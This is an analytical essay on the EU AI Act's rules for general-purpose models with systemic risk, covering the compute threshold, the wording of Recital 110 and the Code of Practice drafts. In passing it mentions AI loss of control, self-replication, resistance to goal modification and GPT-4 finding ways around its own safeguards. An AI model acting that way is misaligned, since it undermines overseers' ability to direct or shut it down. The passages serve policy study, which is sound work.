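Several reports of the deal mistook this total for a speed. Deutsch wrote of models that use more than 10 trillion trillion operations "per second", and Agence Europe called 10^25 a measure of "computing speed". A developer would need 25 billion of the chips in the example to reach that speed.

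Computing power appealed to the negotiators as a criterion because a developer can calculate it in advance and a regulator can check it without judging the model's abilities. A numerical threshold addressed the industry associations' complaint that nobody could measure whether a model was "very capable", but not Google's objection to the measure itself. Testing capabilities would be more direct, but Kutterer notes that tests are costly, that researchers lack access to closed models, and that results depend heavily on context.

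According to Kutterer, the negotiators debated thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP. For language models like those in the table below, a common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (word fragments) it processes in training. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives 3.2×10^23 FLOP. The other figures in the table come from the same calculation, except the one for GPT-4, whose size OpenAI has not published.

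| Threshold | Training time on the 10,000 chips | Models known in 2023 that would have exceeded it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | 4 minutes | Practically every large language model, including the small open model GPT-J (1.5×10^22) |
| 10^23 FLOP | 7 hours | GPT-3 (3.2×10^23), Meta's Llama 2 70B (8.4×10^23) and anything larger |
| 10^24 FLOP | 3 days | Google's PaLM (2.5×10^24), the open model Falcon 180B (3.8×10^24), GPT-4 |
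| 10^25 FLOP | 29 days | GPT-4, by outside estimates |
| 10^26 FLOP | 9.5 months | None known |

The experts Deutsch cites also thought that GPT-4 was the only model that would automatically cross the threshold of 10^25. Google announced Gemini on the first day of the December talks, and outside estimates later put its largest version above the threshold too.

The highest number in the range, 10^26 FLOP, had already appeared in writing on AI safety. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper on severe risks to public safety, suggested as "one simple approach" that any foundation model trained with more than, for example, 10^26 FLOP might show "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". President Biden's executive order of 30 October then required American developers to report to their government above 10^26, and four weeks later the Spanish presidency put the same number in its compromise. The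 presidency could have taken it from the paper, the order or one of the many people who had read both. In each case the number goes back to an argument about dangerous capabilities, since product-safety law has nothing similar.

Kutterer also credits the "Center for AI Governance" with the idea of regulating models by their computing power, but the study she cites is about how computing power has grown over time. In its June text, Parliament had already asked an AI Office to set a threshold for large training runs, so the negotiators knew of the idea before the July paper appeared.

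The reduction to 10^25 is harder to attribute to safety research. Kutterer asks whether "high-impact capabilities" are the same as the paper's dangerous capabilities, and how the lower threshold relates to them. The reason may have been extra caution. A more practical possibility is that a threshold of 10^26 would have covered no existing model by its computing power, and members of Parliament could hardly have presented an empty tier as a victory over the three governments. At 10^25, the tier included the model behind ChatGPT but no models from Mistral or Aleph Alpha. I know of no negotiator who claimed that GPT-4 was dangerous enough to justify the number.

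Kutterer expects a threshold based on FLOP to "decay over time". Researchers had found that smaller models trained on more and better data could outperform larger ones, so a developer might soon match GPT-4's abilities with much less computing power and stay below the threshold. Meanwhile, as chips get cheaper, developers train more models above it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks training runs, had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. It estimated that these included Mistral Large 2, which Mistral released in July 2024. The negotiators had foreseen the problem and empowered the Commission to amend the threshold as algorithms and hardware improved.

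A compute threshold for general-purpose models does not cover specialised ones. Kutterer argues that highly capable narrow systems may also be hazardous, and asks why their makers should be exempt even from the transparency duties. People worried about engineered pathogens would share this concern, because a model that only designs proteins might be more useful to an attacker than a chatbot.

### Designation, rebuttal and open models

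Under the draft of 6 December, the Commission could also place a model below the computing threshold in the upper tier, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It would consider factors such as the number of parameters, the data, the model's autonomy and access to tools, and its business and private users. It could therefore include a small model that turned out to be unusually capable.

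A provider had to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the requirements, or of learning that it would. A company whose training plan showed that a model would pass 10^25 floating-point operations would therefore have to report before the model existed. Under the November compromise, the two weeks began only once the model met the requirements. The earlier notice is useful to people worried about risks during development, although the Commission would only receive information at that point. Article 3 of the final Act also excludes models used solely for research or prototyping before release from its definition of general-purpose AI models.

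In practice much depended on the companies. The Commission said after the deal that they were "best placed to make this assessment", Techzine reported.

A provider above the threshold could argue that, "exceptionally", its model posed no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission found the arguments insufficient, the model stayed in the systemic-risk tier. The burden of proof therefore lay with the developer, as the pause letter had demanded, but a developer that failed to prove its case only had to evaluate and protect its model, whereas under the letter it would have had to stop. Kutterer suggests that the drafters allowed rebuttal because so little was known about the risks of these models. She expects providers to use it often, since the definitions of capability and risk refer to each other.

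Below the threshold, a developer that published its model under a free and open-source licence, including the parameters and information on architecture and use, would only have to adopt a copyright policy and publish the training summary. Above the threshold, it would have the same duties as other providers. Kutterer sees this as a balance between the AI safety community, which worried about misuse, and open-source developers, who stressed the benefits of shared knowledge. She adds that there was no accepted definition of an open model, so companies could call a release "open" while withholding important parts.

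This arrangement leaves a problem for anyone who fears misuse of the most capable models, because once a model is published, other people can remove its safeguards. The drafters listed the "potential to remove guardrails" among the factors that influence systemic risk, but did not prohibit the open release of any model.

Mistral benefited from the exemption. Carme Artigas, the Spanish secretary of state who led the talks for the Council, told reporters that the company would probably not have to meet the rules yet because it was still in the research and development phase. The open licence and modest size of Mistral's next model, Mixtral 8x7B, were better grounds for exemption than the one she gave.

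### What the drafters borrowed

The drafters took much of the agreement's structure from two EU laws of 2022 on technology companies. Kutterer compares its two tiers to the Digital Services Act, which gives all online platforms basic duties and requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and mitigate "systemic risks". EU law therefore already used the phrase "systemic risks" and the verbs "assess" and "mitigate" before the extinction statements. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2023 position paper, Brakel and Uuk also proposed a recital on "significant systemic harms to society as a whole". Under the standard for shared wording, this similarity is weak evidence that the paper influenced the agreement.

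The November and December drafts both included a recital linking the AI Act to the Digital Services Act. If a very large platform embedded a model in its service and managed the risks under the Digital Services Act, the authorities should presume that it also met the corresponding duties in the AI Act, unless significant new systemic risks emerged. Kutterer objects that this assumes the platform developed the model. The presumption fits Google when it uses its own model in its search engine, but it is odd for Microsoft's Bing, which relies on OpenAI's GPT-4.

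The procedure for entering and leaving the upper tier comes from the Digital Markets Act, the law on dominant "gatekeeper" companies. Under that law, a company must notify the Commission when it crosses certain thresholds, such as 10,000 business users in the EU. It may then present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that it should, "exceptionally", not count as a gatekeeper. The AI drafts use almost identical wording but set a deadline of two weeks instead of two months. Apple and Microsoft were using this right of rebuttal for four of their services when the negotiators copied it. Putting the burden of proof on the developer is therefore a standard device of EU competition policy, though it resembles precautionary reasoning.

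The negotiators kept the figure of 10,000 business users as a factor for designation but made capability, presumed from computing power, the main test. The number of customers is an obvious measure in a law about market power, but a poor measure of dangerous capability, because one user with bad intentions may be enough to cause serious harm. Making capability the main test moved the scheme away from the Digital Markets Act and closer to what safety researchers had recommended, though reach remained part of the draft definition of systemic risk.

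The annex on designation probably also borrows from the safety debate. The December drafters told the Commission to consider a model's inputs and outputs, such as "biological sequences". That phrase was not in the November text, and it makes little sense as a concern about copyright or small firms. Biden's order, issued five weeks earlier, had set a separate, lower reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on "biological sequence data", a measure aimed at biological weapons. Because the match is quite specific and the order was recent, this is better evidence of influence than the general talk of systemic risk.

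The drafters left out other parts of the safety agenda. "Corrigibility", the clearest trace of the safety literature in Parliament's text, does not appear in the drafts of 28 November or 6 December. On 28 November the officials had justified the upper tier with a precautionary argument similar to the pause letter's, writing that a model's outputs "may not be known and understood" when its developer releases it. That argument was gone by 6 December. Brakel and Uuk had asked for assessment by an outside certifier and continuous checks on customers, and the drafters adopted neither. Brakel and Uuk had also wanted the same rules for all general-purpose systems, so the institute was not proposing tiers in July.

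Some groups offered the negotiators complete paragraphs. *RCG Position Paper* (Bas, 2023), published in October during the Spanish presidency, set out wording for six recommendations, four of them on frontier models. Bas wrote it on behalf of Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, an organisation that works on global catastrophic risks. The paper shows that negotiators had access to such proposals, but not that anyone used them. Kutterer thinks the debate on existential risk "likely played a role" in linking capabilities to systemic risk, together with time pressure and the example of the Digital Services Act.

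### What each side gained, and the vote of February 2024

Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach to models "seems to have prevailed". Parliament won binding duties with fines, a threshold written into the law and a central supervisor. In return, it gave up Article 28b's broad risk and data duties for every foundation model. The three governments won codes of practice, light rules for most developers and the open-source exemption. The Commission gained the most power, since it would designate models, approve codes and host the AI Office.

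Parliament may also have made concessions on other issues in exchange for its success on models. Agence Europe thought the Council had the upper hand in the second part of the talks, when governments secured exceptions for police use of remote biometric identification and an exemption for military AI. No participant's account confirms such a trade, but the negotiators settled these issues in one package.

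France, Germany and Italy received the agreement coldly. Bertuzzi (2024) reports in Euractiv that France tried to delay the ambassadors' vote and gather enough opposition to win concessions or even reject the text. Belgium, which had taken over the presidency in January, offered the governments the text unchanged and kept to a tight schedule, partly to limit lobbying. The German digital minister, Volker Wissing, was isolated in his own coalition and gave way. Italy held the presidency of the G7, where AI was an important subject, and did not want a quarrel.

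The French government was also divided. The economy ministry was critical, but the culture ministry wanted to protect rights holders, and the interior ministry was satisfied with the exceptions for the police. Interests in copyright and policing, which do not depend on any view of extinction, thus helped the rules on systemic risk pass the Council.

The ambassadors approved the text unanimously on 2 February 2024. According to Open Future's *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024), France had held out on models because it thought the training summary too broad and the systemic-risk threshold too low. It finally agreed "with strict conditions", including that the Commission reassess the threshold and criteria for systemic risk. ANSA's *EU countries reach agreement on AI* (2024) likewise reported that France's remaining doubts were put off until implementation. France had reason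 to expect another chance to raise them then, because the Commission still had to issue around 20 pieces of secondary legislation and planned to staff much of the AI Office with experts seconded from national governments.

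## What "systemic risk" means in the AI Act

A provider in the upper tier has to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", so the term's meaning determines which dangers it must look for. If the term covered only disinformation and biased output, the catastrophic-risk arguments of 2023 would have had little effect on the law beyond a compute threshold, set in FLOP. Legislators explained the term in a binding definition in Article 3 and a longer list of examples in Recital 110.

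### The definition, clause by clause

Under the text that Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted in 2024, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. Article 3 defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Kutterer sees this as a rough attempt to capture "frontier" models, the industry's name for the newest and most capable ones.

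She also asks which risks the word "specific" leaves in the definition. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 lists made-up answers, bias, disinformation, the spread of weapons and cybersecurity, among other risks, but most of them had already appeared in smaller models. The only one she counts as newly observed came from connecting GPT-4 to other systems, which let it find dangerous alternatives to something its own safeguards blocked. Self-replication, in which a model copies itself, was still hypothetical. A strict reading of the clause would exclude nearly every risk known in 2023. A more sensible reading is that a risk can be specific to advanced models if they make it much worse, for example by giving a working recipe for a nerve agent when a small model gives only a garbled one.

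Because the Act defines "high-impact" capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, a model's capabilities can lose that status even if the model has not changed. Suppose a 2024 model can help someone build a weapon, and a few years later dozens of models are far more capable. The old model's capabilities would no longer be "high-impact", although the weapon would be as deadly as before. The fixed computing threshold limits this problem, but only until the Commission raises it.

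The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market". This is a strange measure for a catastrophe, and it reflects the Act's main legal basis, the EU's power to regulate the internal market. The phrase excludes little, since an epidemic would disrupt trade too. The impact can come from the models' reach *or* from negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Kutterer, who worked from the leaked December draft, describes reach *and* negative effects as joint requirements. Requiring both could exclude a dangerous model with few users, but under the Act's wording a single customer may be enough if the effects are grave.

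A study of Russian disinformation that the Commission published in 2023 similarly proposed that the more dangerous content is, the smaller the audience it needs to reach before the risk becomes systemic. Kutterer warns that this method doesn't transfer directly to models, because their output doesn't reach the public the way a post on a platform does. But it would suit a pathogen, where the audience might be one person.

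Negative effects count if they are "actual or reasonably foreseeable", the same limit as in Parliament's Article 28b. Legislators acknowledged in Recital 111 that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better after its release. In Recital 114 they partly addressed this by asking providers to assess risks continuously, so a danger becomes foreseeable once users discover it. Providers may also find it hard to call a danger unforeseeable if hundreds of experts and 28 governments described it in the public warnings of 2023.

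Finally, the risk must be one "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain", meaning the firms that build on a model and the people who use their products. The clause fits a bias that thousands of products inherit from one model. It also fits help with weapons fairly well, since the same answer may be available through each of those products. It fits loss of control badly, because a model that escaped its developer's control in the laboratory could do harm without customers.

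Legislators addressed part of this problem in Recital 97, which says that the duties for models should not apply to purely internal uses that do not affect other people's rights, but that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". But the Act also excludes models still in research and development, so it is unclear which rule would apply to a company that kept its best model in-house and used it to develop the next one.

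Kutterer calls these definitions "tautologically structured". The Act defines systemic risks as those specific to high-impact capabilities, and high-impact capabilities as whatever the most advanced models can do. Under Recital 111, any model with such capabilities presents systemic risk, so a model can meet the definition without anyone having to identify a danger.

The chain of definitions ends with high-impact capabilities, which are defined by comparing models with each other, without reference to risk. The Commission can therefore tell which models belong in the upper tier, but neither it nor the provider can learn from the definition what is dangerous about them. This matters most when a provider tries to rebut the presumption, because it must show that its model lacks risks that the law attributes to capabilities the model has. Kutterer adds that no common method exists for identifying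 systemic risk. In finance, where the term is older, it describes a failure that spreads through the whole system.

### Recital 110 and the source of its wording

The dangers named in Recital 110 include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, serious consequences for public health and safety, harm to democratic processes and to public and economic security, and "illegal, false, or discriminatory content". Much of this vocabulary comes from the Digital Services Act. Recital 120 of the AI Act, which describes what that law requires of large platforms, refers to "actual or foreseeable negative effects on democratic processes". Recital 110 also lists factors that make systemic risks worse, including a model's autonomy, its access to tools and the way its developer releases it.

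The rest of the recital lists risks that "international approaches have so far identified". Two documents setting out such approaches had appeared a few weeks earlier. One was the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, whose principles France, Germany and Italy had wanted to use instead of binding rules. The other was *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), which 28 countries and the EU supported (Fortune, 2023). The table compares every item in this part of the recital with the closest earlier wording.

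| Danger in Recital 110 | Closest earlier text | What the drafters changed |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse, or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Bletchley, same words | Nothing |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, including lower barriers to weapons "development, design acquisition, or use" | G7 code, same words | Left out "including for non-state actors" |
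| Offensive cyber capabilities: "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" | G7 code, same words | Left out a remark that these capabilities can also serve defence |
| Tool use, including the capacity to "control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure" | G7 code, same words | Left out the label "risks to health and/or safety" |
| Models "making copies of themselves" or training other models | G7 code, same words | Nothing |
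| "Harmful bias and discrimination" | G7 code, nearly the same | Left out breaches of laws such as those on data protection |
| "Disinformation or harming privacy", with threats to democratic values and human rights | G7 code, same phrases | Reversed the order |
| A chain reaction that affects "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community" | G7 code, same words | Nothing |

The mistakes are even better evidence of copying than the matches, because people working independently are unlikely to make the same ones. Both the code and the recital omit the comma in "design acquisition" and contain the ungrammatical phrase "an entire domain activity". In the item on cyberattacks, the G7 wrote of "the ways in which systems can enable vulnerability discovery". The recital reorders that sentence and drops "which", leaving "the ways in vulnerability discovery".

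The borrowing continues in Recital 115, on cybersecurity, where the drafters recommend "operational security measures for information security" to protect model weights, algorithms, servers and data sets. The G7 code had used the same phrase about the same four things. The drafters almost certainly copied the code and took the item on control from the Bletchley Declaration, since the code has no equivalent. Kutterer's summary of the draft of 7 December already includes weapons, cyberattacks, control problems and self-replicating models, so the copying took less than six weeks.

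The drafters had a good practical reason to copy the G7 code's list. *G7 Countries Establish Voluntary AI Code of Conduct* (Crouse, 2023) reports that the G7, whose members include the EU, France, Germany and Italy, released the code on 30 October. The three governments that most opposed binding rules for models could hardly object to a list they had approved. Nobody involved has confirmed this motive, and the drafters may just have needed a list quickly.

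The list was older than the code. *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, by the AI company Inflection AI, describes the code as building on the commitments that American companies had made at the White House in July 2023. Those commitments, which von der Leyen praised in her September speech, already covered weapons, cyber capabilities and self-replication. Concerns that safety researchers had raised therefore reached EU law through documents that companies and governments had negotiated elsewhere. This is strong evidence that those concerns influenced the wording, but it suggests that lobbying in Brussels contributed little.

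Some of the drafters' small changes made the list stricter. They removed the words about non-state actors, so the item on weapons more clearly covers help to governments as well as terrorists. They also removed the remark on defence, which gives a provider less support for arguing that a model good at finding software flaws is useful to the people who repair them. The largest change was that the EU used the list to explain a binding duty, whereas the G7 had asked organisations to give these risks attention "as appropriate" under a voluntary code.

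### What a recital can do

Recitals "do not bind on their own", according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page on an unofficial site about the Act and its 2026 amendments. Courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles, but the EU's Court of Justice has held that a recital cannot justify departing from an article's wording.

Suppose a provider tests its model for bias and cyberattacks but not for the ability to copy itself to another computer. The Commission can argue that the provider breached Article 55, which requires it to assess systemic risks. It cannot fine the provider for breaching Recital 110, but it can cite the recital to show that legislators had this risk in mind and that the provider could have foreseen it. The provider would have to reply that self-replication does not meet Article 3's definition of systemic risk, perhaps because nothing suggested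 that its model was capable of it. The recital makes that reply harder but does not rule it out.

If the article and the recital conflict, the article prevails. Small models also produce discriminatory text, so a provider could argue that bias is not "specific" to the most advanced models, even though the recital lists it. That argument would be harder to make about designing weapons or evading human control, which depend more on a model's capabilities. The definition therefore favours the dangers raised in catastrophic-risk arguments over those Brando Benifei had worried about, whether or not anyone intended this.

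### Extinction in name and in substance

*The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress*, published in January 2024 by the Brussels think tank CEPS, says the risk of human extinction that von der Leyen had mentioned "thankfully doesn't appear in the AI Act". The essay attacks longtermism, the view that influencing the far future should be the main priority of today's policymakers. It argues that policymakers compare a measure with doing nothing, and that they discount later effects because money has other uses and the effects may never come. At a discount rate of 3% a year, damage of €1 trillion a century from now counts as about €52 billion today. Longtermists set the rate at zero, the essay says, so the worst distant scenario outweighs everything else.

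CEPS is right about the wording. Neither "extinction" nor "existential" appears in Recital 110 or in the definition of systemic risk, and the drafters did not even adopt "catastrophic" from the Bletchley Declaration. The greatest harm they mention is one that affects a whole city, community or "domain activity".

But most of the list concerns abilities that safety researchers cite when they explain how AI could cause an extreme disaster. A model that pursues aims its makers did not intend, copies itself, trains other models and controls physical systems resembles the machine that the pause letter warned about. Recital 110 describes several ways AI could cause human extinction, which the extinction statement had not done, but it does not mention extinction itself.

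The G7's words on weapons and self-replication do not show that its members think AI may threaten humanity's existence, although Information Age's *G7 warns of AI self-replication risk* treats them as "a tacit endorsement" of that view. Governments worried about terrorists with chemical weapons long before they worried about AI, and a minister can fear an attack on one city without believing that AI could kill everyone. *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers worry about extinction, likewise observed that the declaration stopped short of mentioning an AI takeover or everyone's death.

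The items on control and self-replication differ from the others because they had little basis outside AI safety research in 2023. The Act therefore includes some of the substance of the catastrophic-risk argument. Providers have reason to look for the abilities the argument depends on, alongside discrimination and disinformation, but the legislators did not say these abilities matter more than the other risks.

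CEPS's point about discounting has little force against such a list, because a planner who discounts distant harms at 3% would still give almost full weight to a cyberattack next year. CEPS's other main complaint is that people who concentrate on one risk forget the good AI could do against pandemics or climate change. That complaint applies better, because the drafters removed the G7's remark on defensive uses, the only part of the list that acknowledged such benefits.

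### Is the computing threshold precautionary?

The 10^25 FLOP presumption looks precautionary, because it applies before anyone has shown that a model is harmful and leaves the provider to rebut it. Legislators called computation only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", so a company can fall into the upper tier because of a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for danger.

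EU institutions apply the treaties' precautionary principle to food and chemicals as well as the environment. The Commission explained how to use it in a communication of February 2000. Officials should first identify a potentially dangerous effect and evaluate it scientifically, as completely as possible. If the risk is still too uncertain to determine, they may act, but the measure should be proportionate, take account of costs and benefits, and remain open to revision as evidence improves. They may also require the producer to supply the evidence.

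EU judges require some evidence of a risk before it can justify precautionary measures. When the Council banned an antibiotic from animal feed because it might make bacteria resistant to human medicines, the manufacturer, Pfizer, sued. In 2002 the court upheld the ban although the science was unsettled, but held that a purely hypothetical risk, founded on conjecture, would not have been enough.

The rules on systemic risk meet several of these conditions. The uncertainty is real, and legislators acknowledged it. The measure is moderate because it does not stop a provider from selling its model. The Commission can adjust the threshold and supplement it with benchmarks, which matches the requirement to revise measures. In Recital 109, legislators also asked that duties be "commensurate and proportionate to the type of model provider", with simpler ways for small firms to comply.

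The scientific evaluation is the weak point. The negotiators considered thresholds that differed by a factor of 100,000 and published no assessment of why a model becomes risky at 10^25. Nobody had observed self-replication in a model, so a provider could also argue that this danger is conjecture. That argument failed in the Pfizer case but could succeed in another. The Commission could answer that Pfizer lost its market for the product, while an AI company only has to run tests, and that testing is how people find out whether the danger is conjecture.

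The recitals on general-purpose models do not mention the precautionary principle, and a definition built on "reasonably foreseeable" effects belongs to the product-safety tradition. The computing presumption is best described as a precautionary way of deciding which companies must look for risks. Companies in the upper tier are then required to look only for foreseeable risks.

### How researchers have read the term

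After the Act became law, researchers began to work out which systemic risks a provider should look for. In Recital 116, legislators had asked for codes of practice to help establish a "risk taxonomy", an ordered list of the types of systemic risk and their sources. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) was the most systematic early attempt. The lead author, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, had co-written the institute's July 2023 position paper.

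Three researchers screened the titles and abstracts of 1,781 documents from academic databases and kept 86, from which they derived 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources of such risk. "Control" covers AI that acts against human interests, and "warfare" covers AI that makes nuclear, chemical, biological or radiological weapons more effective or more prone to failure. "Irreversible change" covers lasting damage to social structures and relationships. Other categories, such as environmental damage, concentration of power, and harm to animals or to AI capable of suffering, have no counterpart in Recital 110.

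The taxonomy is a weak guide to what the Act covers. Uuk and his co-authors quote the Article 3 definition but treat systemic risks as large-scale threats to whole societies or economies, which drops the requirement that a risk be specific to the most advanced models. They also searched for "catastrophic risk" and "existential risk" alongside "systemic risk". In choosing those keywords, they had already assumed that the term covers risks such as loss of control, so finding loss of control in the results is not evidence that the legal term includes it. They say that they only describe the literature and do not judge whether any of the risks is plausible.

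The same month, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) published *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, a survey of 76 experts. The experts rated 27 safety measures against four dangers taken from the Act: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, CBRN risks, and bias and discrimination. For each measure, the figures below give the lowest and highest share of experts, across the four dangers, who agreed that it would be effective.

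| Measure | Experts who agreed | In the Act for models with systemic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% | Providers must report serious incidents |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% | Yes |
| Audit by a third party before release | 62–87% | Optional; testing may be internal |
| Limits on intolerable risk that halt development or release | 51–78% | No |

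At least 91% of the experts considered each measure technically feasible. But the researchers had asked them to assume that the law would require the measures, that companies would carry them out well and that competent regulators would supervise them. Only 7.9% of the experts worked in industry, against 40.8% in academia and 39.5% in non-profit organisations, so the survey is weak evidence about cost. Although the team was led from the Future of Life Institute and recruited experts in AI safety, it chose the more familiar parts of Recital 110 and had nobody rate a measure against loss of control, which is also in the recital.

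The 2026 debate over biological models concerns a gap in the law. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that designs proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and ESM3 fills in the rest. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters, but the developer, EvolutionaryScale, offers two larger versions only through its own service, which filters requests for safety. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from intention to release, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: design, learning from tests, building and weaponisation.

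Recital 110 seems to cover this danger, and the drafters included "biological sequences" in the annex on designation. But only a *general-purpose* model can pose systemic risk under the Act. ESM3 can be built into many products, and it has more than a billion parameters, which Recital 98 treats as a sign of generality. However, the typical models given as examples in Recital 99 generate text, audio, images or video. The Commission's 2025 guidelines then gave two indicators of a general-purpose model: training with more than 10^23 FLOP, and the ability to generate language or to turn text into images or video. ESM3 produces proteins, so it does not meet the second. The Commission also gives models that simulate physical systems as an example of models that do not qualify.

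Qureshi and colleagues believe that ESM3 easily passes the computing-power test, since they give 1.07×10^24 FLOP for the smallest version. That figure is probably wrong. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 771 billion tokens needs about 6.5×10^21 FLOP. The higher figure fits the largest, 98-billion-parameter version much better. If so, the smallest version, which anyone can download, meets neither the computing-power indicator nor the language one, and dropping the language requirement would not be enough to bring it under the Act.

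Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the Commission could interpret "significant generality" more broadly and then designate ESM3 as a model with systemic risk, or rewrite its guidelines, which do not bind the courts. Neither step needs a new law, and they would combine the two. They also suggest that legislators could amend the Act so that a specialised model can pose systemic risk, or that the EU could put such models on its export control list.

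Researchers disagree about whether the gap is dangerous. Peppin and colleagues, in a 2025 paper that Qureshi and colleagues cite, think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real risk of an attack. Qureshi and colleagues reply that making several steps easier raises the chance of completing the whole chain, but they admit that their ratings are subjective and that obtaining materials and a laboratory remains a serious obstacle. Under the precautionary principle, this disagreement would be a reason to evaluate the models, but the Act as the Commission reads it doesn't require anyone to do so.

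## The dispute over which risks the Code of Practice should cover

Legislators left it to a code of practice to help list the types of systemic risk and specify how providers in the upper tier should assess them. The drafters would therefore have a large say in which of the dangers in Recital 110 those providers tested for.

### Independent chairs and three public drafts

The Commission's AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts, five chairs and eight vice-chairs, to draft the Code. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the office chose them for their expertise and for having no financial interest in the outcome. They ran four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk. Hundreds of people from companies, universities and civil society took part. The chairs also held workshops for providers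 and met representatives of member-state governments and the European Parliament.

Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement, chaired the group on technical risk mitigation. The list of risks was formally the job of the risk assessment group, chaired by Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna. Bengio could still have influenced the list, since the chairs of the three systemic-risk groups took joint responsibility for the final chapter on safety and security. Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair of the governance group, had also worked on extreme risks. He was the lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, the 2023 paper that had suggested a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The chair of that group, Marietje Schaake, had a different background, as a Dutch former member of the European Parliament known for criticising the power of technology companies.

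The chairs published their first draft on 14 November 2024, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The second draft followed on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025. Legislators had wanted the final version by 2 May, but the Commission published it in July.

In its feedback form on the first draft, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the EU AI Office gave participants two weeks to comment. The form allowed 2,000 characters for most answers on transparency and copyright but only 500 for each answer on systemic risk. Participants therefore had about 80 words to say which risks the chairs should add. The Office still received 354 responses, and 336 more on the second draft. In December, the chairs warned that some passages might be unchanged only because they had not yet got to them.

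### How the list of risks changed

In the table, "mandatory" means that a company following the Code had to treat the risk as systemic and assess it.

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Cyber offence | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
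| Loss of control | Mandatory | Mandatory, as "loss of human oversight" | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Automated AI research | Mandatory, as a separate risk | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Manipulation | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Large-scale discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory if illegal and not due to misuse | Optional | Provider draws on it when listing possible risks, then decides |
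| Privacy and other fundamental rights | Not among the six listed risks | Provider must consider them | Optional | Provider draws on them when listing possible risks, then decides |

DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* lists the six risks in the November draft. Signatories had to base their risk assessment on this list, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI Code of Practice*.

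The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) explains how the chairs chose which risks to cover. They started from the definition in Article 3, then considered whether a harm could spread quickly, set off other harms, be hard to reverse or be caused by only a few people. Finally, they asked whether major international documents recognised the risk, whether a provider could assess it, and whether anyone had already shown how to do so. Discrimination met these tests, with the limits shown in the table.

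By March the chairs had dropped the three practical tests, explaining that such considerations might change and could depend on the provider. This mattered for discrimination, which does well on all three. The G7 code names bias, and researchers have measured it in language models for years. The first of the chairs' remaining criteria was whether a risk is specific to the most advanced models, and discrimination does much worse on that test.

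Suppose the Lyon company now has a model above the 10^25 FLOP threshold, and the model ranks job applicants lower if their writing suggests a certain ethnic origin. Under the December draft, the company would have had to treat this as a systemic risk and define a level at which the risk became unacceptable. Under the March draft, it could have concluded that smaller models do the same and taken no further action under the Code. If the model also gave useful advice on nerve agents, the company would have had to assess that risk under every version.

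The mandatory risks changed too. In December the description of manipulation mentioned election interference and "fundamental rights or democratic values". In March the chairs rewrote it to focus on techniques that the Act bans in AI systems, such as subliminal ones, and left out elections. In July they put democratic processes and fundamental rights back. Some of the risks that worried the rights groups therefore stayed mandatory throughout, but only where a model deceives or persuades people.

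In March the chairs changed "loss of human oversight" back to "loss of control" because participants had found the original name clearer. The July text describes this risk as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and names resistance to goal modification as one possible source. This is close to the undefined term "corrigibility" in Parliament's June 2023 text, but it gives companies a much better idea of what to look for.

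### The negotiators' protest

In March 2025 eight people who had negotiated the AI Act complained to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president responsible for technology, that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy was "now suddenly entirely voluntary". They wrote in the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues, 2025) that "this was never the intention of the trilogue agreement" and asked her to reject any Code that did not reflect the agreement.

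The signatories were worried about providers that might adopt "more extreme political positions", help a foreign power interfere in an election or restrict the freedom of information. The warnings of 2023 had hardly covered such harms, which come from the model's owner and can occur even if the owner keeps control of the model and prevents criminals from misusing it. The signatories did not ask the chairs to remove any risk, including loss of control, from the mandatory list.

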